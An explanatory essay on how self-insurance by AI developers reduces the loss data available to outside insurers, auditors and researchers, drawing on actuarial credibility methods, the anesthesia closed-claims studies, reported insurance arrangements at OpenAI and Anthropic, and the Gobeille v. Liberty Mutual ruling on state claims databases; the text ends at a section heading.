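# When AI developers insure themselves: what outside insurers and auditors can no longer see

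## How claims make a risk measurable, and what self-insurance takes away

Liability insurance covers what a company owes when its product or work harms somebody. The company pays a premium, and the insurer pays the injured party, up to the limit of the policy. An insurer that covers many companies over many years collects loss data, which are records of what went wrong, how often, why and at what cost. Actuaries, who are insurance statisticians, use loss data to price the next year's policies. An independent risk assessor is anyone outside a company who judges how dangerous its product is, whether an insurer, actuary, auditor or safety researcher. Most of them would rather work from loss data, as a record of real accidents, than from the company's own assurances.

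A company can also self-insure, which means paying for its losses out of its own funds. Large companies in many industries do this for at least part of what they might owe, and some AI developers now do too. The record of their accidents can then stay inside the company. How much information outsiders lose depends on what they could see before and on how insurers use claims to measure risk.

### From one accident to a pooled database

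Friedland's actuarial textbook *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques* follows a sample car-insurance claim from start to finish. The accident happens on November 15, 2008, but the insurer doesn't hear of it until February 20, 2009. A claims adjuster checks that the policy was in force on the day of the accident, reads its exclusions (the clauses that remove certain kinds of loss from coverage), and looks at how bad the injury is, who was at fault, and whether anyone else might owe part of the money. The adjuster then records an estimated cost of $15,000.

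In April the insurer pays $1,500 towards medical expenses, but it has doubts about the claim and pays an outside adjuster $500 to investigate. By September the estimate of the remaining cost has risen to $30,000. In March 2010 the insurer pays another $24,000, for lost wages and further treatment, and closes the file. Almost a year later it has to reopen the file and pay for lawyers as well. When the claim closes for good in March 2012, it has cost $49,000, more than three times the first estimate.

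Every one of these steps leaves an entry. Werner and Modlin, in a textbook on insurance pricing, list the usual fields of a claims database: the dates of the accident, of the notice and of each payment, the sums paid and still set aside, the legal costs, and sometimes details such as the type of injury. A second database holds the policies, and that is where the insurer records exposure, the amount of activity that could cause a loss. For home insurance the unit is one house for one year. For an AI model it might be a query. A policy number links the two databases, and the link matters a good deal, because claims without exposure are only a pile of accidents. With both, an actuary can calculate:

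frequency = number of claims ÷ exposure

severity = total losses ÷ number of claims

expected loss per unit of exposure = frequency × severity

In Werner and Modlin's example, 100,000 claims on 2 million units of exposure give a frequency of 5%. Losses of $300 million give a severity of $3,000 per claim. Each unit therefore costs the insurer $150 on average, before expenses and profit.

One insurer's claims are often too few to support such a calculation, so insurers also send their figures to a common pool. Verisk, which runs one of the largest pools for property and liability insurers, holds 39 billion premium and loss records and more than 1.9 billion claims. It processed about 15,000 submissions of statistics in 2025, according to its *Core Lines 2025 Year In Review Report*. A claim like Friedland's probably enters the pool as a few codes and amounts. These are useful for setting rates,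 but most of the details of what happened remain in the insurer's claim file.

### Who pays, who handles the claim, who may read the record

In the car example one insurer bears the loss, handles the claim and owns the record. Three different parties can do these jobs.

Under many commercial policies, the policyholder pays the first part of each loss, called the retention. A company that raises its retention far enough is self-insured for everything except its worst accidents. Some companies formalise this arrangement with a pure captive, an insurance company that they own and that covers only their risks. A pure captive issues policies and keeps accounts as other insurers do, but the losses stay within the corporate group. It can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, to cover the largest losses. A self-insured company without a captive can buy much the same protection from an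 excess insurer, which pays only the part of a loss above the retention.

Self-insured companies often hire a third-party administrator, a firm that handles claims without bearing the losses. Friedland describes administrators that manage a claim from the first report to the final payment and send details to their client every month or quarter. The resulting claims records can be as good as any insurer's. Friedland uses "insurer" for both insurance companies and self-insured organisations, since both have to estimate what they will owe.

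Self-insurance can leave all the loss data intact, but it changes who controls access to it. A commercial insurer reads the claim file because it pays the claim, and it then has its own reasons to share the figures with a reinsurer or a pool. When the company bears the loss itself, it is free to publish all its records, but an outsider who wants to see them needs the company's permission, a contract or a law. The administrator may hold the files of a hundred self-insured companies, but it works for those companies, and their contracts govern what it can do with the records.

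When an AI developer insures itself, outsiders may lose an independent check on the developer as well as data. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how insurers hold losses down by watching how policyholders behave, charging riskier ones more, refusing cover to those who skip precautions and investigating claims before paying. A pure captive can do all of this too, but it answers to the company it is supposed to be checking, which is presumably one reason Trout would bar pure captives from a proposed insurance mandate for AI developers. Commercial cover doesn't guarantee that outsiders learn anything either, since Trout also reports that critics have found insurers underpricing risk to win customers, and even encouraging policyholders to hide information.

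### How many claims are enough

Accidents arrive at random, so last year's claims are a noisy guide to next year's. Actuaries handle the noise by mixing what they have just observed with what they believed before. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, imagine carpenters whose recent injuries point to a price of $5 per $100 of payroll when the current price is $10. The new price should fall somewhere between the two:

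estimate = Z × observed rate + (1 − Z) × prior rate

Z is the credibility of the observation, a weight from 0 to 1. In the most widely used method it depends only on n, the number of claims:

Z = √(n/1,082), capped at 1

*Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions* (Atkinson, 2019) shows how the figure of 1,082 claims is derived. Suppose an actuary is willing to give the observed rate full weight once there is a 90% chance that it lies within 5% of the true rate. If claims occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. When the expected number of claims, n, is large, the distribution is close to a normal curve, which has 90% of its area within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. The actuary therefore needs 1.645 × √n to equal 5% of n, so n is (1.645/0.05)², or 1,082. With fewer claims, the square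 root in the formula for Z reduces Z just enough to keep the random error that enters the estimate the same size as it would be with 1,082.

The 90% and the 5% are conventions, and Mahler and Dean acknowledge that choosing them takes judgment. Requiring 95% confidence would raise the threshold to 1,537 claims. Conventions can still become rules, as when the US tax authority uses 1,082 deaths as the threshold for pension plans that adjust its standard mortality table to their own experience.

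The assumption that claims are independent is less reliable, at least for AI. When one fault causes many claims at once, the variance of the claim count exceeds its mean, and the threshold for full credibility is multiplied by the ratio of variance to mean. If claims always came in batches of ten, full credibility would take 10,820 claims. Batches seem likely, because Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for an AI insurance market, that over 80% of deployments rely on three model providers.

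The threshold of 1,082 claims applies only to frequency. For severity, Mahler and Dean multiply it by the square of the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of claim sizes divided by their mean. If that coefficient is 3, an actuary needs nine times as many claims, or about 9,700.

Atkinson passes on a warning from another actuary, Don Behan, about using the word "credibility" with people outside the profession. Data with low credibility may be accurate, but there is too little of it to deserve full weight. People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a Z of 1 as evidence that the claims came from the right companies, when it shows only that there are plenty of claims. This second mistake does more damage once companies start to self-insure.

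### When the two largest firms leave

An invented example makes the difference plain. Ten firms sell the same kind of product. Two are large and eight are small, and in one year their records look like this:

| | Exposure (million units) | Claims | Claims per million units | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two large firms | 800 | 640 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| Eight small firms | 200 | 400 | 2.0 | 0.61 |
| All ten firms | 1,000 | 1,040 | 1.04 | 0.98 |

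While all ten firms buy insurance and their insurers pool the claims, outsiders can work out a rate of 1.04 claims per million units, with a credibility of 0.98. When the two large firms self-insure and keep their records to themselves, the visible claims drop to 400 and the credibility drops to 0.61.

The loss of precision is fairly modest. At the 90% level, the random error in the observed rate grows from about 5% to about 8%. The bias is far bigger. The visible rate has nearly doubled, from 1.04 to 2.0, even though no product has become more dangerous.

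An actuary could use the old industry rate as the prior. The estimate would then be 0.61 × 2.0 + 0.39 × 1.04, or about 1.62, which is still more than 50% above the true figure. Waiting for more data makes the estimate worse. After three such years the small firms have supplied 1,200 claims and Z has reached its cap, so the formula gives their data full statistical credibility and puts the industry rate at exactly 2.0.

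A rate of 2.0 is accurate for an insurer that covers only the small firms, but wrong for anyone who wants to know how dangerous the product is across the industry or has to quote a price to a large firm. The error can also make the industry look safer than it is. If the large firms had the rate of 2.0 and the small ones 0.8, outsiders would see 0.8 when the true industry rate was 1.76. Outsiders cannot tell whether their figure is too high or too low without some information from the missing firms. To work out frequency, they would need only each firm's total claims and total exposure, without names or case histories.

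### What an excess insurer sees

Self-insured companies may still buy cover for their largest losses, and one might hope that the excess insurer keeps a window open. It is a small window. Suppose the two large firms each keep the first $10 million of every claim, and suppose (the figures are again invented) that claim sizes follow a Pareto distribution, a common model for losses in which a few are enormous. With a minimum claim of $100,000 and an exponent of 1.5, the chance that a claim exceeds some amount x is

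(100,000/x)^1.5

For x = $10 million this is 0.01^1.5, or 0.001. One claim in a thousand gets through.

The two firms have 640 claims a year between them, so the excess insurer can expect 0.64 claims a year. It receives none in slightly more than half of years. At that rate, it would need about 1,700 years to collect 1,082 claims.

The average claim under this distribution costs $300,000, of which $20,000 lies above the retention. The excess insurer therefore carries about 7% of the expected cost but sees only 0.1% of the claims. Those claims average $30 million, so they are a poor sample of what ordinarily goes wrong. A Pareto distribution with an exponent below 2 also has infinite variance, so no number of claims would give the average cost full credibility. In practice, policy limits cap the insurer's share, which makes the number needed finite but still large.

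An excess insurer can negotiate for more information. It can ask for a list of the claims below the retention before it agrees to a price, and Friedland includes notifying the reinsurer among the ordinary steps in handling a claim that looks likely to exceed the retention. But the insurer gets this information as a party to a contract, so an auditor or safety researcher sees it only if the contract lets the insurer share it.

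### What the anesthesia files showed

A claims record can show why losses happened as well as how often. In the 1980s, American anesthesiologists read claims files to find those explanations.

Anesthesiologists had a strong motive to find out what was injuring their patients. They made up 3% of insured physicians but accounted for 11% of the money paid for patient injuries, according to Cheney (1999), in *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project*, and their premiums were soaring. Comprehensive information on the causes was scarce, and serious injuries were too rare to study easily from hospital records, even with several hospitals taking part. Insurers, however, had been gathering such cases from all over the country to settle them. In 1984 the society's president, Ellison Pierce, started a set of safety programmes, including the Closed Claims Project, which was assigned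 to a committee chaired by Frederick Cheney.

The newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) announced the search in *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data* (1986). It lists the sources as the St. Paul Fire and Marine Company and a group of physician-owned insurers. So insurers owned by the profession they covered could be persuaded to open their files, at least to members of that profession.

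Practising anesthesiologists volunteered to read claim files in the insurers' offices. A typical file contained the hospital and anesthesia records, statements by the staff involved, expert reviews, summaries of sworn testimony, and the cost of the settlement or jury award. The reader filled in a standard form. An investigator at the project then reviewed the reader's judgment of the cause and the quality of care, and called in a second investigator when it looked doubtful. If they still disagreed, three investigators decided. The database held no names of patients, doctors, hospitals or insurers, and nobody could match an entry to the file it came from. APSF's *Closed Claims Project Subject of ASA Panel* gives an interim count of nearly 3,000 claims from about 30 insurers. By 1999 Cheney had more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurance organisations, and the participating companies covered some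 14,500 of the country's roughly 23,000 practising anesthesiologists.

The first 900 claims included 14 in which a young, healthy patient under spinal anesthesia went into sudden cardiac arrest, a pattern that no single hospital was likely to have noticed. The staff responded properly every time, but six patients died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage. The investigators suspected that ordinary heart massage sent too little blood to the brain in patients with this kind of nerve block, and they urged doctors to give epinephrine early, when the heart first slowed severely. Later reports by others supported the advice.

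Breathing problems accounted for a large share of all claims, and an especially large share of deaths and brain damage. The most common problems were inadequate ventilation, a breathing tube in the gullet instead of the windpipe, and difficulty placing the tube. The society's standards committee considered these findings when it required pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, and carbon dioxide readings, which confirm that the tube is in the right place. The claims involving difficulty placing the tube led to a separate set of guidelines.

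Trout, Koyejo and colleagues write that the project's best practices "helped drive a sharp reduction in fatalities". Cheney is more cautious. Death and brain damage fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 31% in the early 1990s, but Cheney acknowledges that the share could have fallen because minor claims increased. For example, if severe claims stayed at 56 while minor ones grew from 44 to 125, the severe share would drop from 56% to 31%. Falling premiums since the mid-1980s do suggest that severe injuries declined, and the pattern of the change is consistent with monitors having helped. Severe claims from poor ventilation and misplaced tubes, which the monitors can detect, became less common, while those from difficult tube placement, which better monitoring should not affect, stayed roughly steady.

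It is harder to show that the monitors came in because of the project. Doctors were already using both in the mid-1980s, when the reviewers had barely begun, and Cheney does not suggest that the standards would have gone unwritten without the claims. On Cheney's account, the claims supplied the only substantial national evidence for the standards at the time. They seem to have helped, though nobody can measure how much.

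The project also could not calculate the risk of an anesthetic from its 4,000 claims files. The insurers knew how many doctors they covered but not how many anesthetics those doctors gave, so there was no measure of exposure to divide the claims by. In 1994 the project helped set up a separate registry to study cardiac arrest in children, where the claims often left the mechanism unclear. Sixty-three institutions reported nearly 300 cases from more than a million anesthetics, a frequency of 2.7 arrests per 10,000.

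The files were also old, because a claim took about five years from the injury to reach the database. That delay is tolerable in anesthesia, where a misplaced tube does the same harm in 1995 as in 1985. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can finish alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double fifteen times before a comparable claim reached a database. They therefore expect loss data on AI to go stale quickly, and they are probably right about frequency and severity. But an account of why a system failed may well stay useful after the failure rate has changed.

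## How AI developers came to carry their own losses

The anesthesia reviewers had files to read because insurers covered most of the profession. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no such history. Most of what the public knows about their insurance comes from one newspaper report and one stock-market filing, and both describe cover well below what the companies might owe.

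### OpenAI's and Anthropic's cover

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with the help of Aon, an insurance broker, according to Dey's summary for Reuters, *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits*. The figure came from people familiar with the policy. Another person said the amount was significantly lower, but all of them agreed that it was far too small to cover the multibillion-dollar lawsuits OpenAI might lose. The report also said that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to insure itself and had discussed forming a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. Reuters could not verify the account, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to its request for comment. The report is reasonable evidence that OpenAI was discussing a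 captive in 2025, but it does not show whether OpenAI ever formed one.

The same report covered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and, according to one person with knowledge of the matter, was partly using its own funds to cover potential settlements. A month before the report, a federal judge in California had given preliminary approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with a group of authors who had sued over copyright. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) describes the settlement as the largest in the history of copyright, but says it is unclear how much of it Anthropic will pay directly.

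Anthropic gave its own account a year later, on October 26, 2026, when it filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company must publish before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully pay for the copyright settlement, which suggests that insurers paid some of it. If so, at least one insurer probably has a file on the case, and Anthropic looks more like a company with a very large retention than one with no insurance.

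Even a large copyright settlement is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. The authors objected to how Anthropic had obtained and used their books, and they would have had the same complaint even if Claude had never given anyone a harmful answer.

Anthropic's IPO filing says that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, as quoted in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). According to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026), a single insurer or even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident. Sellers also found uncapped indemnities in the filing. An indemnity is a contractual promise to pay another party's losses, and without a cap, Anthropic could owe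 the full amount, however large. Anthropic still buys some ordinary insurance, since the filing mentions the rising cost of policies that protect directors and officers against lawsuits.

Lawyers draft such warnings partly to protect the company from disappointed shareholders, and they tend to list everything that could go wrong, so the passage on insurance is not an estimate. But it is consistent with what Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, had told the Financial Times a year earlier, that insurers lacked enough capacity for the companies that provide models.

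Anthropic became much richer between the two accounts. When Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) covered the Financial Times report, Anthropic had raised $32 billion from investors and OpenAI $60 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by the time of the filing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The $1.5 billion copyright settlement came to almost 5% of everything Anthropic had raised by October 2025, but only about 1% of what it held a year later. A company with that much cash might well choose to bear such a loss itself even if an insurer offered to cover it. A shortage of cover therefore explains why developers began to think about self-insurance, but it may not explain why they continue.

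OpenAI may eventually publish a similar document. Two law firms were working on its share offering in September 2026, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 had reached the public through a journalist, Ed Zitron, rather than through the securities regulator. The accounts show a net loss of $60.4 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, so any fund for future claims against OpenAI would have had to come from investors, much as the Financial Times had described.

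### Captives for data centres

The AI industry is using more captives, mainly to insure buildings. In *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*, Naik (2026) interviewed Michael Serricchio, who leads the US and Canadian captive business at Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker. Serricchio expects "explosive growth" in captives that insure data centres. These sites are often bigger than any that traditional insurers have covered, and many stand on cheap land prone to tornadoes, floods or drought. A captive also lets its owner reinvest the premiums. More than 6,000 captives now operate worldwide and write about $240 billion of premiums a year, nearly a fifth more than two years earlier.

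This kind of self-insurance should deprive independent risk assessors of relatively little information. Insurers have long records of storms and fires, and a tornado damages a data centre much as it damages a warehouse, so they could make a fair guess at the risk to a building even if its owner told them nothing. For harm done by a model, such as bad medical advice or an agent deleting a customer's files, they have no comparable substitute for the developer's own records.

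The same captive could still end up covering both kinds of risk. Serricchio expects some liability to enter these captives along with construction and property risks, and a company that already owns a captive can ask it to write another kind of policy. Outsiders might not notice the new policy. Serricchio declined to discuss individual companies because the deals are sensitive, so even a captive's existence may not be public.

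### Why cover is short

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Wilkins's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI* reports that three major insurers asked for permission to do so in late 2025, and it quotes the complaint that AI is "too much of a black box". Verisk drafts standard wording that insurers can adopt, and its optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026.

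These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, because they are the ones that buy ordinary liability policies in large numbers. But a hospital or bank whose insurer will not cover its AI system has good reason to ask the developer for an indemnity, and a developer that agrees takes on a loss that an insurer might otherwise have paid and recorded.

Correlated losses are a harder problem than unfamiliar ones. In *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, Kalinich describes what insurers cannot afford as a mistake by an AI provider that becomes a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". An invented example shows why. An insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a limit of $1 million and a 1% chance of a total loss in any year. The expected cost is

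1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $10 million a year

If the losses are independent, the insurer will see about ten a year, and $20 million will cover them in all but one or two years in a thousand. Suppose instead that all 1,000 customers use the same model, and that each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that hits every one of them. The expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the fault occurs. It therefore needs fifty times as much in reserve to cover every claim. Insurers don't know where real customers fall between these extremes.

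Insurers also doubt their ability to cover large AI losses, according to EconoFact, because they fear that the costs could be very high and have no reliable record of incidents from which to predict the risk. Even an insurer that had covered every frontier developer since ChatGPT appeared would have only a few years of claims, many of them probably already out of date.

Insurers' databases may already contain AI losses that are not labeled as such. Many cyber and general liability policies cover harm involving AI without mentioning it, and EconoFact notes that it can be hard to prove whether AI played a part in, say, a cyberattack. An insurer that pays such a claim may record it only as a data breach. Part of the data shortage therefore comes from how insurers classify claims, not from self-insurance.

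A small market for AI insurance exists. In a post for LawAI, a legal research organisation, Trout lists a few specialty insurers and several start-ups, among them Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch, that are competing to price AI risk and offer dedicated cover. According to EconoFact, most such policies are fairly narrow and often cover things that older policies already covered. Insurers could still learn something from them about how AI fails when customers use it.

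### The loop between missing data and missing cover

These difficulties can reinforce one another. Without loss data, an insurer cannot estimate frequency or severity, so it sets a low limit, adds a large margin to the price or excludes AI altogether. A developer that cannot buy enough cover pays its losses from its own funds, perhaps through a captive. The records of those losses stay with the developer, so insurers know little more when it next asks for a quote.

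OpenAI went to a broker, obtained less cover than it needed and, as far as the reports show, only then considered paying its own losses. Insurers were already short of data by then, because the products were new and few cases had reached a settlement or a verdict. Self-insurance can't have caused that lack of data, though it can prolong it.

An exclusion can have the same effect without anybody choosing to self-insure, because a business that loses its AI cover has to pay for its own AI losses. Its insurer may reject a claim on the basis of one clause, without investigating why the model failed, and many businesses that know about the exclusion won't file a claim. Each insurer has a sound reason to avoid a risk it can't price, but if they all exclude AI losses, none of them will learn how to price that risk.

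Cyber insurers also began without good data on how often attacks happened and what they cost, partly because organisations had no duty to report most incidents other than breaches of personal data, according to another post published by LawAI. Insurers suffered heavy losses in the 2010s, according to Semafor, and then raised premiums, narrowed their cover and made more use of data. Cyber cover became easier to buy as incidents accumulated. Insurers can therefore escape the loop, although the cyber market took years to do so and its data is still far from complete.

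Frontier AI is a less promising case in one respect. Cyber insurers could learn from thousands of companies that ran similar software, and losing any one of them as a customer made little difference. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and Trout and colleagues estimate that three of them supply the models behind most deployments. If those three don't share their records, an insurer can't replace them with data from smaller developers, whose models and customers probably differ.

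Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, worries mainly that businesses would put off using AI if they could not insure it. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes four US government interventions to build a robust American market in AI insurance. One is an incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that writes technical standards. Insurers could then learn from accidents they had not paid for. The database would still need a measure of exposure, and it would include incidents that never become public only if companies reported them.

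Better data alone would not produce enough cover for a catastrophe. If the industry as a whole lacks the capital to pay, as Anthropic's filing suggests it might, insurers could not cover the loss even with a precise estimate of the risk. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* mentions catastrophe bonds as a possible way round this. Investors in these bonds receive interest and lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens, so the capital comes from outside the insurance industry. But investors would also want to know how likely the disaster was, and the article treats the lack of historical data as the core difficulty.

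### What stays with the developer

A developer that pays its own losses still creates most of the records an insurer would want. The table shows who can usually read them.

| Record | If a commercial insurer pays | If the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Incident logs | The insurer can ask for them before it sells a policy and when it investigates a claim | The developer decides who sees them |
| Complaints that never become claims | The insurer sees few of them, unless the policy requires notice | The developer alone |
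| Settlement terms | The insurer knows the amount and usually the reasons | The parties, and the court where a judge must approve the terms |
| Reserves, or money set aside for expected claims | The insurer estimates them case by case | The developer, which may publish a total if it is a listed company |

Commercial insurance would still leave outsiders without some of the information in users' complaints. A user who receives dangerous advice, ignores it and writes to the company has reported a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Insurers do not pay for near misses, so few would appear in a claims database, however much insurance the developer bought.

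Lawsuits make some of the rest public. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT about his mental health, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed the product to foster psychological dependency. Anyone can read such an allegation and test it against the evidence that comes out in court, which most claims files don't allow. But lawsuits cover only the cases people choose to bring, so they don't show how many other users had similar conversations or how many came to harm. If the parties settle privately, the public may never learn how a court would have judged the evidence. Anthropic's copyright settlement became public in such detail because it was a class action, in which a judge has to approve the terms.

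A stock-market listing adds a different kind of record, because a listed American company has to publish regular accounts. According to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026. Under US accounting rules, a company records a liability when a loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. Investors need that figure, but it is of limited use to a safety researcher because a single total for legal claims can combine copyright, employment disputes and injuries to users.

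Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticizes the filing for including little about risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. The description is fair, but securities law exists to protect investors and was never likely to produce a safety report. The securities regulator also does not vouch for the filing's contents, and the cover carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged its accuracy or adequacy.

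Reinsurers and customers' insurers can also learn something about the losses. A captive that buys reinsurance has to answer the reinsurer's questions, but developers that struggle to find insurers will probably struggle to find reinsurers too. Customers who lose money because of a model can claim on their own policies, and their insurers then learn what happened to the customer. They may not learn why the model behaved as it did, since only the developer is likely to have the training records and internal tests. Exclusions mean fewer of these claims, and indemnities send some of the losses back to the developer.

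### The argument over pure captives

Trout argues that pure captives share less information than other insurers and do little to correct a developer's incentives. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance and would lose business if developers insured themselves. Trout discloses this and says the company did not fund the research.

An insurer with many policyholders can compare them, notice that one has twice the usual number of accidents, and pass on what the safer ones do. A pure captive insures only its owner, so it sees only its owner's losses. Its staff may understand those losses very well, but they have nothing to compare them with and no other policyholder to warn.

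A company might take too little care even when the law makes it liable for the harm it does. It may not have enough money to pay for the worst accidents, which economists call being judgment-proof. It may also be racing its competitors, expect the government to rescue it, or have founders who are too optimistic. In Trout's model, outside insurance helps only if the insurer has better incentives than the company it covers and its efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. A captive insurer belongs to the company it insures, so there is little reason to expect its judgment to be much better than that company's.

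Supporters of self-insurance can start from the same model. Economists call the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay moral hazard. A company that pays for its own accidents has no moral hazard of this kind, because it keeps the money it saves by preventing harm. Commercial insurance weakens the incentive to prevent harm, and the insurer has to restore it by supervising its customers. An insurer that does not understand AI may supervise them badly, in which case a self-insured developer could easily be more careful than an insured one.

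How far this defence goes depends on the size of the loss. Suppose a developer can pay at most A, and a precaution lowers the yearly probability of an accident costing L by an amount d. The precaution is then worth

to society: d × L

to the developer: d × the smaller of L and A

If A is roughly Anthropic's $131 billion and the precaution lowers the probability of a $1.5 billion accident by one in a thousand, the precaution is worth $1.5 million a year to both society and the developer, so self-insurance doesn't weaken the developer's incentive to take it. With a $300 million policy that paid from the first dollar, the developer would bear only $1.2 billion of the loss and would value the precaution at $1.2 million a year, unless the insurer adjusted the premium to reflect the precaution.

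For an accident that costs $1 trillion, the same precaution is worth $1 billion a year to society and only $131 million to the developer. If it cost $500 million a year, it would be worthwhile for society but, on this calculation, not for the developer. The figures are crude. Shareholders would also lose the value of the business, which strengthens the developer's incentive. On the other hand, Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so not all of its cash would be available to victims. No plausible correction would close the gap for the largest accidents.

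A captive does not close this gap either, since the money still comes from the same group of companies. But the parent company can't easily spend money held in a ring-fenced captive on chips, so more of it should be there when somebody has a claim. The captive also has to set a premium, so somebody inside the group has to quantify the risk every year. A $300 million commercial policy wouldn't cover much of a trillion-dollar loss either, which is why Trout favours a mandate aimed at catastrophic losses, with a specialised insurer that a few major developers would ideally own together.

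Trout's case against captives is therefore strongest for catastrophes. Trout expects insurers to help less with ordinary product accidents, because harmed or disappointed customers can already take their business elsewhere. But ordinary accidents happen often enough to produce usable loss data, while catastrophes would produce few claims under any arrangement. A developer could have strong incentives to prevent ordinary accidents and still leave outsiders unable to tell how often they happen.

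## Health plans in the United States: what was lost when self-insured employers could withhold claims

Outsiders never had much loss data on frontier AI, so nobody can measure how much of it self-insurance has hidden. American health insurance went through a similar change, but several states had already been collecting medical claims from insurers and employers for years. In March 2016, the Supreme Court ruled that most self-insured employers could refuse to submit theirs. The states could then compare their databases from before and after the ruling.

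### What the states were collecting

An all-payer claims database combines medical claims from private insurers, employers' health plans and, in most states, Medicare and Medicaid, the public programmes mainly for older people and people on low incomes. Maine's 2003 law, which required nearly all private payers to report, became the model for other states, according to Carman, Dworsky and colleagues (2021), in *The History, Promise and Challenges of State All Payer Claims Databases*. Each claim shows the diagnosis, the treatment, who provided it and what the plan and the patient paid. Payers also report everyone they cover, including people who never saw a doctor, which gives researchers the measure of exposure that the anesthesia reviewers lacked.

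Vermont set up its claims database in 2009. Al Gobeille, who chaired the state's health care board, wanted to know how well doctors were controlling the blood sugar of Vermont's type 1 diabetics and how often they saw them, according to Vermont Public's *Big Health Data Case Makes Vermont A Legal Testing Ground* (2015). Claims are better for counting visits than for assessing blood sugar control, because they leave out test results (Schneider, *All-Payer Claims Databases*, 2017). The databases also miss uninsured people and denied claims.

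A state that wants to study its whole population needs claims data from self-insured plans. According to Brookings (2020), these plans cover 61% of people with employer health insurance and about a third of everyone with health insurance of any kind.

### Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual

Liberty Mutual, an insurance company, paid its employees' medical bills from its own funds. Its health plan covered staff in all 50 states and hired Blue Cross, a health insurer, as third-party administrator. Vermont law required Blue Cross to report the claims it handled, even when someone else paid them. According to Justia's *Gobeille v. Liberty Mut. Ins. Co* (2016), the plan told Blue Cross not to comply, because disclosing confidential information might breach the plan's duties to its members, and went to court. Blue Cross already had the files. About half of the claims data it managed came from self-insured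 employers, according to Rosenbaum, a professor of health law, so Vermont could lose much of the data Blue Cross reported.

The central law in the dispute was the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on benefits that private employers provide. ERISA overrides state laws that "relate to" an employee benefit plan. Read literally, that phrase would cover an enormous number of laws, so the Court had narrowed it in earlier cases. ERISA still overrides some state laws, including those that govern a central matter of plan administration or interfere with administering plans uniformly across the country.

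Vermont lost 6–2. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, reasoned that ERISA already requires plans to report to the federal Secretary of Labor, which makes reporting a central part of running a plan. Vermont wanted additional reports, and other states could demand different ones, so a national plan might have to satisfy dozens of agencies. The Source on Healthcare's *Court Rules 6-2 in Gobeille* notes that the majority did not require Liberty Mutual to show that Vermont's law had cost it anything.

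Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Sotomayor, replied that the two kinds of report had different purposes. The federal reports help the Secretary check that a plan is solvent and properly managed, while Vermont wanted to know how its residents obtained care and how well that care worked. Ginsburg also thought the burden was speculative. Mann, in *Opinion analysis*, similarly objects that the majority said only that such rules "could" create wasteful costs, even though Vermont had asked for data in a standard format that the insurer already used.

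Ginsburg and Mann seem right about Vermont. The employers' worry about the other states was more reasonable. Some states had developed their own data layouts, and some collected more data than others, according to the State All Payer Claims Databases Advisory Committee's *Report with Recommendations Under Section 735* (2021). Health plans expected the work to grow as more states joined. Privacy was a real concern too. Carman and colleagues explain that an identifier that follows patients from one insurer to the next makes a database much more useful but can put their privacy at greater risk.

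Some employers also wanted to protect the exemption for its own sake. After the ruling, Mershon reported that David Lansky, who led an employers' health group, said these employers believed in "an iron wall around ERISA". An employer with that view might refuse even a request that was cheap and safe to meet, in case agreeing encouraged states to make more.

The Court left a possible way around its ruling. Kennedy wrote that the Secretary of Labor "may" have the power to require similar data. Justice Breyer, who voted with the majority, saw no reason why the Secretary could not collect what the states needed or delegate the job to them. A single federal format would have addressed the concern about fifty conflicting ones. But Mann warned that employers' plans and insurers could challenge such a rule, since some justices probably doubted that an agency could permit what the Court had just said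 the statute forbade.

### How much disappeared

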